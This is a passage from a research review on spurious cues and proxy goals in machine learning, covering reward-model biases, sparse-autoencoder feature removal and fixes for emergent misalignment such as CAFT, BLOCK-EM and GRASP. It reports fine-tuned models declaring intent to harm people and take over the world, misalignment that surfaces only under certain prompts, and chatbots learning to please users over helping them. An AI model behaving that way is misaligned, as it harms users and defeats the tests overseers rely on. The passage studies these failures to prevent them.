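PRISM scored 87.8 percent on one benchmark, against 83.6 percent for standard training of a similar model, and the scores it gave responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. On a second benchmark, it had the best average of the models compared, at 71.0 percent. But it was right on only 46.9 percent of that benchmark's hardest pairs, which are designed so that style favours the wrong answer. That is slightly worse than guessing, so removing the correlation with the listed cues evidently did not stop style from misleading it.

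In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add *ties* to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. Either answer is equally likely to count as the winner, so the model predicts best by giving both the same score. The researchers apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the score.

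A tie teaches the model nothing if it already gives both answers the same score. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary comparisons first, then select the ties where its scores differ most. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected benefit of a tie with a score difference of m is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2).

A difference of 3 therefore counts about six times as much as a difference of 1. A strong preference between equally good answers is always a mistake, so this is another way to use a model's own mistakes. It works even if the ordinary training data contain no exceptions.

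In one experiment, a language model had to recommend one of two hotels. Only price, distance and star rating mattered, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with the better hotel. The researchers reversed those correlations in the test data. Accuracy was 92.1 percent with 500 selected ties and 74.6 percent with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the spurious cue was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4 percent with selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ones.

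Moya and colleagues had to know which hotel details were irrelevant, but not which of them the model was using. Their method therefore requires less knowledge than naming the cue, and it could cover cues that nobody suspects if a rewrite changes many features together. Someone must still establish that the rewritten answer is as good as the original, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to do this reliably outside controlled tasks. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a reward model's internal features, but it also starts from paired examples of a known bias. Ng and colleagues' theorem would replace such knowledge with a record of who made each judgement, but only under strong assumptions.

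### Does finding known biases show that unknown ones would be found?

Rediscovering known biases such as length and formatting is a useful minimum test, because a search that missed them would not deserve much trust. UNMASK's result on CivilComments is better evidence, because a simpler search based on word statistics found none of the eight demographic groups. But success with known biases may not carry over to unknown ones, for several reasons.

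The language models that propose cues have probably read about the well-known biases. Wang and colleagues try to limit this problem by not telling the model that it is looking for biases. RewardExplainer was exposed more directly, because its training data included two sets of examples built around known weaknesses of reward models. Known biases are also likely to be the easier ones to find, which people noticed because they are common and simple to describe.

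Wang and colleagues tested the first stage of their search by planting three biases in a reward model's scores. This stage often proposed the right feature even when the bias was weak compared with random noise, but it did much worse when very few or nearly all of the sample answers had the feature. They conclude that their search probably found every obvious and widespread bias but missed some of the others. The planted biases were also familiar ones, involving section headers, lists and opening words like "Sure". Planting obscure cues would be a better test, and the triple spaces are better evidence than any of the rediscoveries.

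Rare features matter because training can make them common. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 has a feature that raises its score by 1. If β is 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of that feature by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it appears in about 69 percent of answers. In practice, the feature might stay rare because training never samples an answer that has it. But if training does make it common, a search based on a few hundred of the original model's answers would probably have missed it.

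Repeating the search on the trained chatbot's answers would help, because a feature that training has exploited is no longer rare in them. But the search would still depend on its judge. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if Claude rates it unfavorably, so the search would miss a flaw that both Claude and the reward model rate favorably.

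## Can looking inside the model replace labelled examples?

The methods so far judge a model by its outputs, so they need inputs on which a model that learned the wrong cue or goal behaves differently from one that learned the right one. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, has described the problem of doing without such inputs. Two classifiers give identical answers on all the available labelled data, but only one does so for the intended reason, and the task is to tell which. Because the answers are identical, the evidence has to come from how the classifiers compute them.

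Marks distinguishes an easier and a harder version of the problem. In the easier one, researchers have unlabelled examples on which the classifiers disagree, which DivDis and ACE also need. In the harder one, they have no such examples.

### Features in place of neurons

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A single number in such a list, a neuron, usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

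x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + error.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, called a *feature*; fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active; and b is a constant. Training keeps the error small while pushing most of the fᵢ(x) to zero for any given text. No one specifies in advance what the features mean. One might be active on words like "she" and "her", and another on the names of university departments. People interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

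### Nurses and professors

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such features to solve a small instance of the harder version, with a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87 percent of the time and their profession only 62 percent.

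They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on the training data, and listed the 67 most influential features. People read examples for each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, mostly because they concerned gender. The researchers switched off those 55 and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set, in percent.

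| | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced labelled data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT came close to what balanced labels would have achieved, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. It needed features rather than individual neurons to do this. People could understand almost none of the neurons, and when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5 percent.

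This is consistent with the theorem that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the intended cue. The labelled biographies fit a gender task as well as a profession task, and someone who wanted a gender classifier could have kept the 55 features and switched off the other 12. The people who read the features supplied the missing information because they knew what a profession is. SHIFT let them apply that knowledge to 67 features without having to think of gender beforehand or find a male nurse's biography.

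Marks and colleagues had built the data set around gender, though, so the experiment was not a blind test. They also used general text, which does include male nurses, to help interpret the features. Marks expects the biographies alone would have been enough, because a feature active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise in them.

### Replacing the readers with a language model

Reading 67 features takes a person little time, but a larger model may have far more. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, gave the job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, it saw the five passages with the highest activation and the words that the feature promoted, and rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept. The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that switching features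 off achieved:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced labels − accuracy before).

The original experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. The automated version also improved biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger. But Claude often gave a 0 to features that were related to the concept. After the researchers adjusted its instructions, its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

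Later benchmarks moved away from testing discovery. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the AI judge with a probe, a simple classifier that finds the features most closely associated with the spurious cue. This avoids the judge's cost and possible biases, but training the probe requires labels for the cue. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare autoencoders. A good score means that an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate features, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have picked out the gender features without knowing about the bias.

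A medical application comes closer to handling an unknown cue, because nobody has to list the spurious cues in advance. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use intensive-care patients' discharge notes to predict which patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. A model can exploit templates, separators and stock phrases in these notes, which reflect a hospital's habits more than a patient's condition. A language model labels each feature as clinically relevant or as an artifact, and the method subtracts all the artifacts during training. The resulting classifiers did better than the same networks with ordinary fine-tuning, but the test notes came from the same database as the training notes. Testing on notes from a hospital with different habits would show more directly whether the method had removed the right features.

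### Features as hard to tell apart as the models

Gender was an easy case because it is easy to see that a feature for "she" has nothing to do with being a nurse. Marks does not expect SHIFT to work when the intended and unintended concepts are close. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart people believe them. The two always agree on statements that people can check. The first classifier might have a feature for "true", and the second a feature for something like "true according to smart humans". People interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and both features would be active in the same places on any text people can check. Telling the features apart could then be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

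Marks suggests understanding a feature by its role in the model's computation, such as which other features it depends on, and not just by the text that activates it. He also suggests looking for problems where the wrong model has to use something easy to notice. Measurement tampering, on which Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, may be such a problem. If cameras guard a vault, a classifier that predicts what the cameras will show must depend on features about cameras for every input, while a classifier that predicts whether the valuables are still there doesn't have to.

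The same distinction applies to proxy goals. A feature for "the right-hand wall" would look out of place in an agent meant to collect coins, even to someone who had never suspected that the wall mattered, but a feature for "what the user will approve of" would look much less out of place in a chatbot meant to help its users.

### A shortcut learned in fine-tuning

Interpretability researchers have since turned from classifiers to chatbots, and to a failure called *emergent misalignment*, which surprised its discoverers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. (Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller data set for a particular purpose.) As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model then said it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world, in answer to questions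 unrelated to code.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, interpret emergent misalignment as a shortcut. Every training example fits two descriptions, "an assistant writes insecure code" and "a malicious assistant is at work", so nothing in the data stops the model from learning malice along with the code. The best evidence for this reading is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they kept the same insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

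Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model's answers were more harmful when the question was closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the broad generalisation an open question. The comparison with spurious cues holds under both explanations, because the training data don't determine how far the model should generalise what it learned.

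*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that light additional fine-tuning is enough to repair emergent misalignment once someone has noticed it, though perhaps not other kinds of misalignment. Emergent misalignment is therefore most useful for testing methods that could have prevented the problem before anyone knew about it.

### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea behind SHIFT while the model is still learning. People first inspect candidate directions in the model's activations and mark the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, CAFT then removes from each activation h its component along every marked direction u,

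h ← h − (u·h)u,

so the model has to learn the task without using that concept. Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, of 24 and 32 billion parameters. They point out that the version based on sparse autoencoders needs a new autoencoder, and people to interpret its features, for every model.

Some evidence suggests that people would recognise the relevant features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7 to 27 percent of features changed at all during fine-tuning, and that a small fraction accounted for most of the change. The features that grew stronger in every model included ones for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Even someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment would find these suspicious in a model trained to give medical or legal advice.

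Even blocking features known to cause misalignment may not be enough to prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning they penalised any growth in these features. This cut misalignment by 93 percent on average across six kinds of training data, and lowered task performance by about 4 percent. But when they trained for longer, the misalignment gradually returned. A new search found more features in the same layer that could produce it, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently come to produce the same behaviour through other features, much as UrbanCars classifiers switched from the background to the object. The selection also relied on prompts known to reveal misalignment, so this method would not have found a problem that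 nobody had seen.

### The largest change as the suspect

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to do without human labels for the unwanted concept. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), examines how fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, a common technique that keeps each weight matrix W fixed and learns a compact change ΔW to add to it. Each training example i contributes a gradient gᵢ, and ΔW ends up roughly proportional to the sum of these gradients. The researchers split each gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and make three assumptions.

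| Assumption | Formally | For insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The spurious part is αᵢuvᵀ, with the same u and v for every example and αᵢ above zero | Every example pushes the model towards malice in the same way, though not equally hard |
| Task complexity | The average task part μ is spread evenly over r directions, so its size in any one of them is at most ‖μ‖/√r | The flaws are of many kinds, such as hard-coded passwords and buffer overflows |
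| Surprise | The average ᾱ of the αᵢ is much larger than ‖μ‖, and than the random variation between examples once averaged | The original model can already write code, but does not expect a programmer to hide flaws on purpose |

In the term uvᵀ, v is the pattern in a layer's input that the change responds to, and u is the pattern it adds to the layer's output.

Over N examples, the spurious pushes all add up in one direction, to a total of Nᾱ. The task pushes are scattered, so they contribute at most N‖μ‖/√r in any single direction, and random variation grows only with the square root of N. If ᾱ is 3, ‖μ‖ is 1 and r is 25, each example adds 3 units on average in the spurious direction and at most 0.2 in any one task direction. The largest direction in ΔW should then be the spurious one. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds this largest direction, written ûv̂ᵀ. Gilligan-Lee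 and colleagues prove that

|û·u| |v̂·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − (a noise term that shrinks as N grows),

where 1 would be a perfect match. In the example, the right side is 0.87 before noise.

GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary, and GRASP keeps only the largest direction of each ΔW from it. The second run starts again from the original model and subtracts from every gradient g its component along the saved direction:

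g ← g − ⟨g, ûv̂ᵀ⟩ûv̂ᵀ,

where the brackets measure how much of g lies along that direction. Unlike CAFT, this leaves the original model's own use of the concept intact and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. The difference matters if the concept is also useful. A model that writes about security, for example, needs to understand malicious intent.

### What GRASP achieved

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three data sets. For the insecure code, they used a model with 32 billion parameters. For the other two, they fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on either subtly wrong medical advice or Reddit posts about personal finance, 70 percent of which were right-leaning. The unwanted effect in the Reddit test was a shift to the right on topics such as immigration and gun control.

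| Test | Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers, all | – | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Task: insecure completions | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | Misaligned answers, all | – | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| | Task: keeps to the style of the training data (0 to 5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
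| Finance posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| | Task: financial substance (0 to 5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and kept 98 percent of the task score. The two versions of CAFT left 0.5 and 2.4 percent of coherent answers misaligned, with task scores of 84.8 and 87.3. GRASP also did better than a variant that took its direction from labelled examples of misaligned answers. With that variant, misalignment came back during a second pass through the data.

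The fall from 59.1 percent overstates the effect, however, because most of the answers behind that figure were incoherent. Coherent misaligned answers fell from 4.0 percent to zero. All the answers came from eight questions, each asked 100 times. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues picked these eight because they produced striking behaviour, and that misalignment was much rarer on a broader set of 48 questions (6 percent, against 20 percent on the eight). The eight questions are therefore a sensitive test but cover few situations.

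GRASP's gains were smaller in the other two tests. On medical advice, it cut misaligned answers from about 20 out of 800 to about 5. On the finance posts, it undid a little over half of the political shift. The model scored higher on the task with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning, but far below the original model, so fine-tuning on these posts made the financial advice worse either way. The largest direction there may have been Reddit's casual style, with the political slant as only one part of it.

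### Does spurious mean surprising?

GRASP has no information about what its user intends. A game studio might fine-tune the same model on the same insecure code to create a convincing villain, and would want to keep the malice, but GRASP would still remove the same direction. The extra information GRASP uses comes from the original model's expectations, which reflect a vast amount of human text and later safety training. The surprise assumption is effectively a guess that whatever departs most from those expectations is unwanted.

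The argument for the bet is that training changes a model most when an aspect of an example is improbable under the model. If the original model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a malicious programmer, its loss on that aspect is −log 0.001, or 6.9. For an aspect with a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.1. The teaching-material experiment is consistent with this argument, because an assistant that shows insecure code to students is not unusual.

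Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so the model had less to learn from it. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets. These experiments indicate that surprise affects how widely a trait spreads. They don't establish that the most surprising trait is the unwanted one, since the researchers suppressed the capitals instead in another run.

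Training with these instructions can also leave misalignment that tests under ordinary conditions mostly miss. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained with such an instruction gave misaligned answers 2 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 13 percent with certain other instructions in place. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought the behaviour back most strongly were those with activations most like the training instruction's. GRASP works differently and may not have this weakness, but a score of 0.0 percent on eight questions cannot rule it out.

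Other evidence weighs against the bet, because a large, consistent change can be what the developers intended. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examined the largest directions of weight change in ordinary chat models such as Llama and Qwen. Some corresponded to mathematical problem solving, which the developers presumably wanted, and others to the use of emojis. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looked for directions shared by many examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set of 5,000. The five most coherent all corresponded to legitimate tasks, including arithmetic and correcting grammar.

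The timing of emergent misalignment is also some evidence against the theory. If malice produced the strongest push, we might expect misalignment to appear early in training. In the runs that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 percent of the task on average before misalignment appeared. This is not decisive, because a change can build up in the weights for some time before it affects answers. But it suggests that stopping training early could be a simpler remedy. In five of the seven runs, doing so avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. It would be useful to know how much GRASP improves on early stopping.

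Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say they chose data sets for which their assumptions plausibly hold. All three pair a broad task with one uniform slant. The researchers checked whether one direction stood out, and found it was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next in the medical test and 2.8 times as strong in the political test. To support the coherence assumption, they also cite earlier work that found nearly the same misalignment direction in models trained on different data. But Li, Dai and colleagues found that this agreement breaks down when the format of the data changes. In one model, the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version made misalignment worse. GRASP is less exposed to this problem than methods that reuse a direction, because it extracts a new one from each data set. Still, three favourable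 cases cannot show how often the assumptions hold for data that was not chosen to fit them.

### When the proxy goal is what the model expects

Many worrying proxy goals lead to behaviour that a language model would already predict. Text on the internet is full of assistants who agree with their customers, so a chatbot that learns to please its users when it should help them is learning a pattern it has already seen. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a persona can be present in every example and still cause little change if the model already assigned it a high probability, and that their theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

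Suppose ᾱ is 0.1 in the earlier example, with ‖μ‖ still 1 and r still 25. The spurious direction now gains 0.1 per example, while a task direction can gain up to 0.2. The bound becomes 1 − 2/(0.1 × 5) = −3, which guarantees nothing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the theorem makes no claim to identify a factor that isn't dominant. But the algorithm always removes the largest direction, which here would be part of the task, and the proxy goal would remain. EIIL failed in a similar way on the coloured digits, when its reference model had already learned the right feature.

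GRASP might also make the opposite error and remove a trait that developers intended. For example, they might fine-tune a chatbot to admit when it does not know something, because it rarely did so before. That trait would be uniform across the examples and surprising to the original model, so it would fit the description of a spurious factor. Checking whether one direction stands out from the rest would not help, because the intended trait would stand out too.

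The assumption doesn't apply to agents like the one in CoinRun, which start from random weights and so haven't already learned anything about coins or walls that the training data could contradict.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise users to inspect the largest directions and use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether each is worth removing. This sensible advice could prevent both kinds of error when a direction represents something recognisable, such as malice in a coding assistant. But it requires a person to interpret the directions, as SHIFT did and as GRASP was meant to avoid. If that person found a direction that was active whenever the chatbot gave an answer its user liked, they would still have to decide whether it represented helping people or pleasing them.

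## How much outside information is needed, and who can supply it?

Most of the successful repairs so far relied on something besides the training data, such as environment labels, 16 extra labels from new conditions, or people's opinions of 67 features. *Side information* is anything beyond input-label pairs that helps distinguish the intended feature or goal from a spurious one. The table lists four kinds, ordered roughly by how hard a judgement each requires from people.

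| Side information | What people have to do | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded variable, such as a date or place | Keep the record | How the variable relates to the label |
| A few group-labelled examples | Mark the cue's value in each example | What the cue is |
| A choice between candidate goals | Say what they want in a few situations | What they want there |
| A verdict on a named cue | Decide whether the model should use it | What the task is really about |

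### Dates, places and other records

Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the intended feature, and also worked out when adding a recorded variable makes it identifiable. Their method, ZIN, uses the variable to divide the data into environments. It searches for the division in which the model's current features are least stable, and trains the model to prefer features that stay stable across environments.

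Let Y be the label, X_v the invariant feature, X_s a spurious one, and ρ(Z) a division based on the recorded variable Z. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows X. The variable has to meet two conditions:

- It adds nothing about the label for someone who already knows the invariant feature. For every division, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v).
- For each spurious feature, at least one division changes how that feature relates to the label, so H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is smaller than H(Y | X_s).

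Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features if both conditions hold. It leaves out an invariant feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proofs cover given features and linear combinations of them, but not features that a deep network has to learn from raw images.

A time stamp can meet both conditions. In one simulation, the intended feature matched the label 90 percent of the time throughout, while the spurious cue matched it 99.9 percent in the first half of the period and 70 percent in the second. With the time stamp, ZIN reached 85.4 percent accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 57.3 percent for standard training and 85.5 percent for IRM, which used the true environments.

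The label itself fails the first condition, because it removes any uncertainty about the label that remains once the invariant feature is known. A serial number for each example also fails, because a flexible enough rule for dividing the examples by serial number can reproduce the labels. EIIL in effect makes such a division by giving every example its own environment probabilities, so it has no comparable guarantee.

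Climate records are a more realistic example of a variable that violates the condition. In the land-cover task, climate affects what grows in a place, so it may provide information about the label that the satellite measurements don't. ZIN reached 62.5 percent accuracy in Africa with climate records and 66.1 percent with latitude and longitude. Standard training reached 58.3 percent, so a variable that violates the condition can still help.

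Several weak annotations can also partly substitute for a missing one. Lin and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious cue, and gave ZIN other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6 percent with one annotation, 63.5 with four and 67.3 with seven, compared with 75.0 for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which may break the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks.

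As with XRM's environments, nobody can fully check the first condition without knowing the invariant feature. For example, two sites might collect handwritten digits. Colour matches the label 85 percent of the time at both sites, while shape matches it 80 percent of the time at one and 70 percent at the other. ZIN would treat colour as the intended feature, even if the intended feature is shape and the labellers at the second site were less careful. Ruling out that possibility requires someone who knows how the sites worked.

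Developers of AI agents could record dates, software versions and the source of each task with almost no effort. These records would help only if the proxy goal matched the intended one more closely in some of the recorded conditions than in others. They would not have helped with the original CoinRun levels, where the two goals matched perfectly in every condition.

### A few dozen labels

When people know the cue, they can label a small balanced set of examples and use it to retrain only the network's last layer, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). This can work because a network that relies on backgrounds to classify birds has often learned to recognise the birds too, but its last layer gives the background too much weight.

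LaBonte and colleagues tested how many labels this takes. Their balanced set for CelebA had 92 photographs from each of the four groups. They replaced some of the blond men with blond women and did the equivalent on the other benchmarks. On average across the benchmarks, a quarter of the worst-group examples (23 blond men on CelebA) gave 67 percent of the full gain in worst-group accuracy over standard training. Some of that gain came from balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, results became erratic with fewer than ten worst-group examples.

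Finding the examples takes more work than these numbers show. Blond men make up 0.9 percent of CelebA's validation set, so someone has to look through about 10,000 randomly chosen photographs to find 92 of them.

LaBonte and colleagues' own method, SELF, compares the finished network with a copy from earlier in training and selects for labeling the held-out examples on which the two disagree most. It then uses the ordinary labels for those examples, in some cases only 20, to adjust the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

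| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 | 77.9 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 79.2 |
| SELF, examples with most disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 81.7 |
| DFR, groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 | 83.0 |

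SELF comes close to DFR, and people can supply its 20 labels without naming the cue. But LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's settings using a small group-labelled set, which required someone to name the cue. The Waterbirds column also makes all the methods that retrain look better than they are, because the official validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a method for describing groups of errors, avoids this leak of group information by drawing a new validation set from the training data.

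The second row of the table seems to offer an improvement without any group information. LaBonte and colleagues found that even retraining on a held-out part of the training data helped, and called this a "free lunch". *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traced the gain mainly to better group balance. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining did not improve on standard training. Balancing the classes also changes the group balance. On CelebA, where blond people are a minority, it raises the share of blond men from 0.9 to about 3 percent. So the gain still comes mostly from the exceptions, and this method helps only when they belong to a rare class.

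### Ten answers for a thousand goals

People need to answer very few questions to choose between candidate goals, as long as the intended goal is among them. ACE needed one answer to choose between two rewards in CoinRun. Each correct yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining candidates, so ten answers can identify one goal out of 1,024. To halve the candidates, a question has to describe a situation in which half of them call for one action and half for another. Finding such situations may be harder than answering the questions.

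If the intended goal is missing from the list, no number of answers about the listed goals will identify it. Ten perfectly efficient yes-or-no questions do not even reveal that it is missing. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers fits exactly one listed goal, so one of them always matches every answer.

Extra questions can show that the surviving candidate is wrong. If it calls for the wrong action in half of all situations, ten more questions about random situations will almost certainly reveal this. If it is wrong in only 1 percent of situations, ten questions will miss the problem 90 percent of the time, and people would need about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Even if they catch it, they learn only that their list of candidates was inadequate.

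People also make mistakes. If each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 percent. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer helps:

| Times each question is asked | Total answers | Chance that all ten majorities are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

A better scheme needs fewer answers, but the error rate limits how few. An answer that is wrong 10 percent of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information, so even the best scheme needs about 19 answers to identify one of 1,024 candidates reliably. At an error rate of 40 percent, it needs about 340.

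That is still feasible, but all these figures depend on people making their mistakes independently. If 60 percent of people would give the same wrong answer to a question, a majority of 101 people will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and asking more people will make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Where people are poor judges

The people who answer are likely to repeat the mistakes in the training data if they share the biases of the people who produced it. Raters who prefer long answers will not correct a reward model that has learned to prefer them, and an expert who helps an agent while it acts can have the same blind spots. People may also be unable to perceive the difference, as when a watermark is too faint to see, or when the features for "true" and "true according to smart humans" look alike on every text people can check.

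People may not know what they want in unfamiliar situations. Someone who uses a scheduling assistant may never have considered whether it should cancel a dinner because one guest has a cough. Two users might answer differently, and the same user might change their mind after a week. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer does not help in such cases, because there is no settled answer to find.

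Pezeshki and colleagues argue that human environment labels can be worse than the environments their method, XRM, discovers. Their best example is the coloured digits, where group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 10.2 percent with the human labels and 69.5 percent with XRM's environments. Colour agrees with the digit label in most pictures in both human environments, so a model that relies on colour does fairly well in each, and group DRO does little to discourage this. XRM puts the digits with misleading colours in a separate environment.

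This shows that a set of labels can work badly with one training method, but the human labels were still informative. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, IRM reached 66.4 percent accuracy on such digits using environments of the same kind. On the other six of Pezeshki and colleagues' seven benchmarks, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy with human labels than with XRM's environments, though often only slightly. The comparison can't test their stronger argument that people can't see some misleading patterns, because they measured worst-group accuracy on groups that people had defined.

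### Programs that put cues into words

Naming a cue is harder than judging one that somebody else has named. Several recent systems therefore use AI models to do the naming. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unexpected associations in vision-language models, which score how well a picture fits a text query. Their method needs no labels and no list of suspected cues:

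1. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, for example 2,000 photographs of televisions.
2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, and a clustering program merges synonyms.
3. The vision-language model ranks the pictures for a query, such as "expensive".
4. The method compares how often each description occurs among the top pictures and in the whole collection.

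In one test, Parent and colleagues turned half of the television pictures grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, and SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. When they removed that concept from the query's internal representation, grey pictures appeared in the results about as often as in the collection. The result on Waterbirds is weaker. SPELUNKA extracted words such as "ocean" and "forest" from the captions, so it detected the backgrounds, but this doesn't show that it had linked them to a kind of bird.

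The captioning model may itself be biased, and Parent and colleagues prove that this need not matter. Let α be the probability that it mentions a feature that is present, and β the probability that it mentions one that is absent. On average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

If it reports smiles in 60 percent of the pictures that have them (α) and 10 percent of the pictures that don't (β), a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 10. The direction is right whenever α is larger than β.

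The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top pictures as for the whole collection. Suppose half of the people smile in bright pictures and half smile in dark ones, but the captioning model mentions 80 percent of smiles in bright pictures and 60 percent in dark ones. If half the collection is bright and the top pictures all are, "smiling" appears in 40 percent of the top captions and 35 percent of all captions. SPELUNKA would then detect a preference for smiles, even though the only preference is for bright pictures. If the captioning model never mentions a feature, α and β are both zero and SPELUNKA can't detect the cue.

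Sample size matters too. With 100 top pictures out of 2,000, the paper's bound guarantees the direction of a difference with 95 percent probability only if the expected difference in the captions is above about 15 percentage points. Most of the differences Parent and colleagues list for pictures of people are smaller, so a replication is better evidence for those. Fifteen associations also came up in a second collection of faces, and 14 of them had the same direction there.

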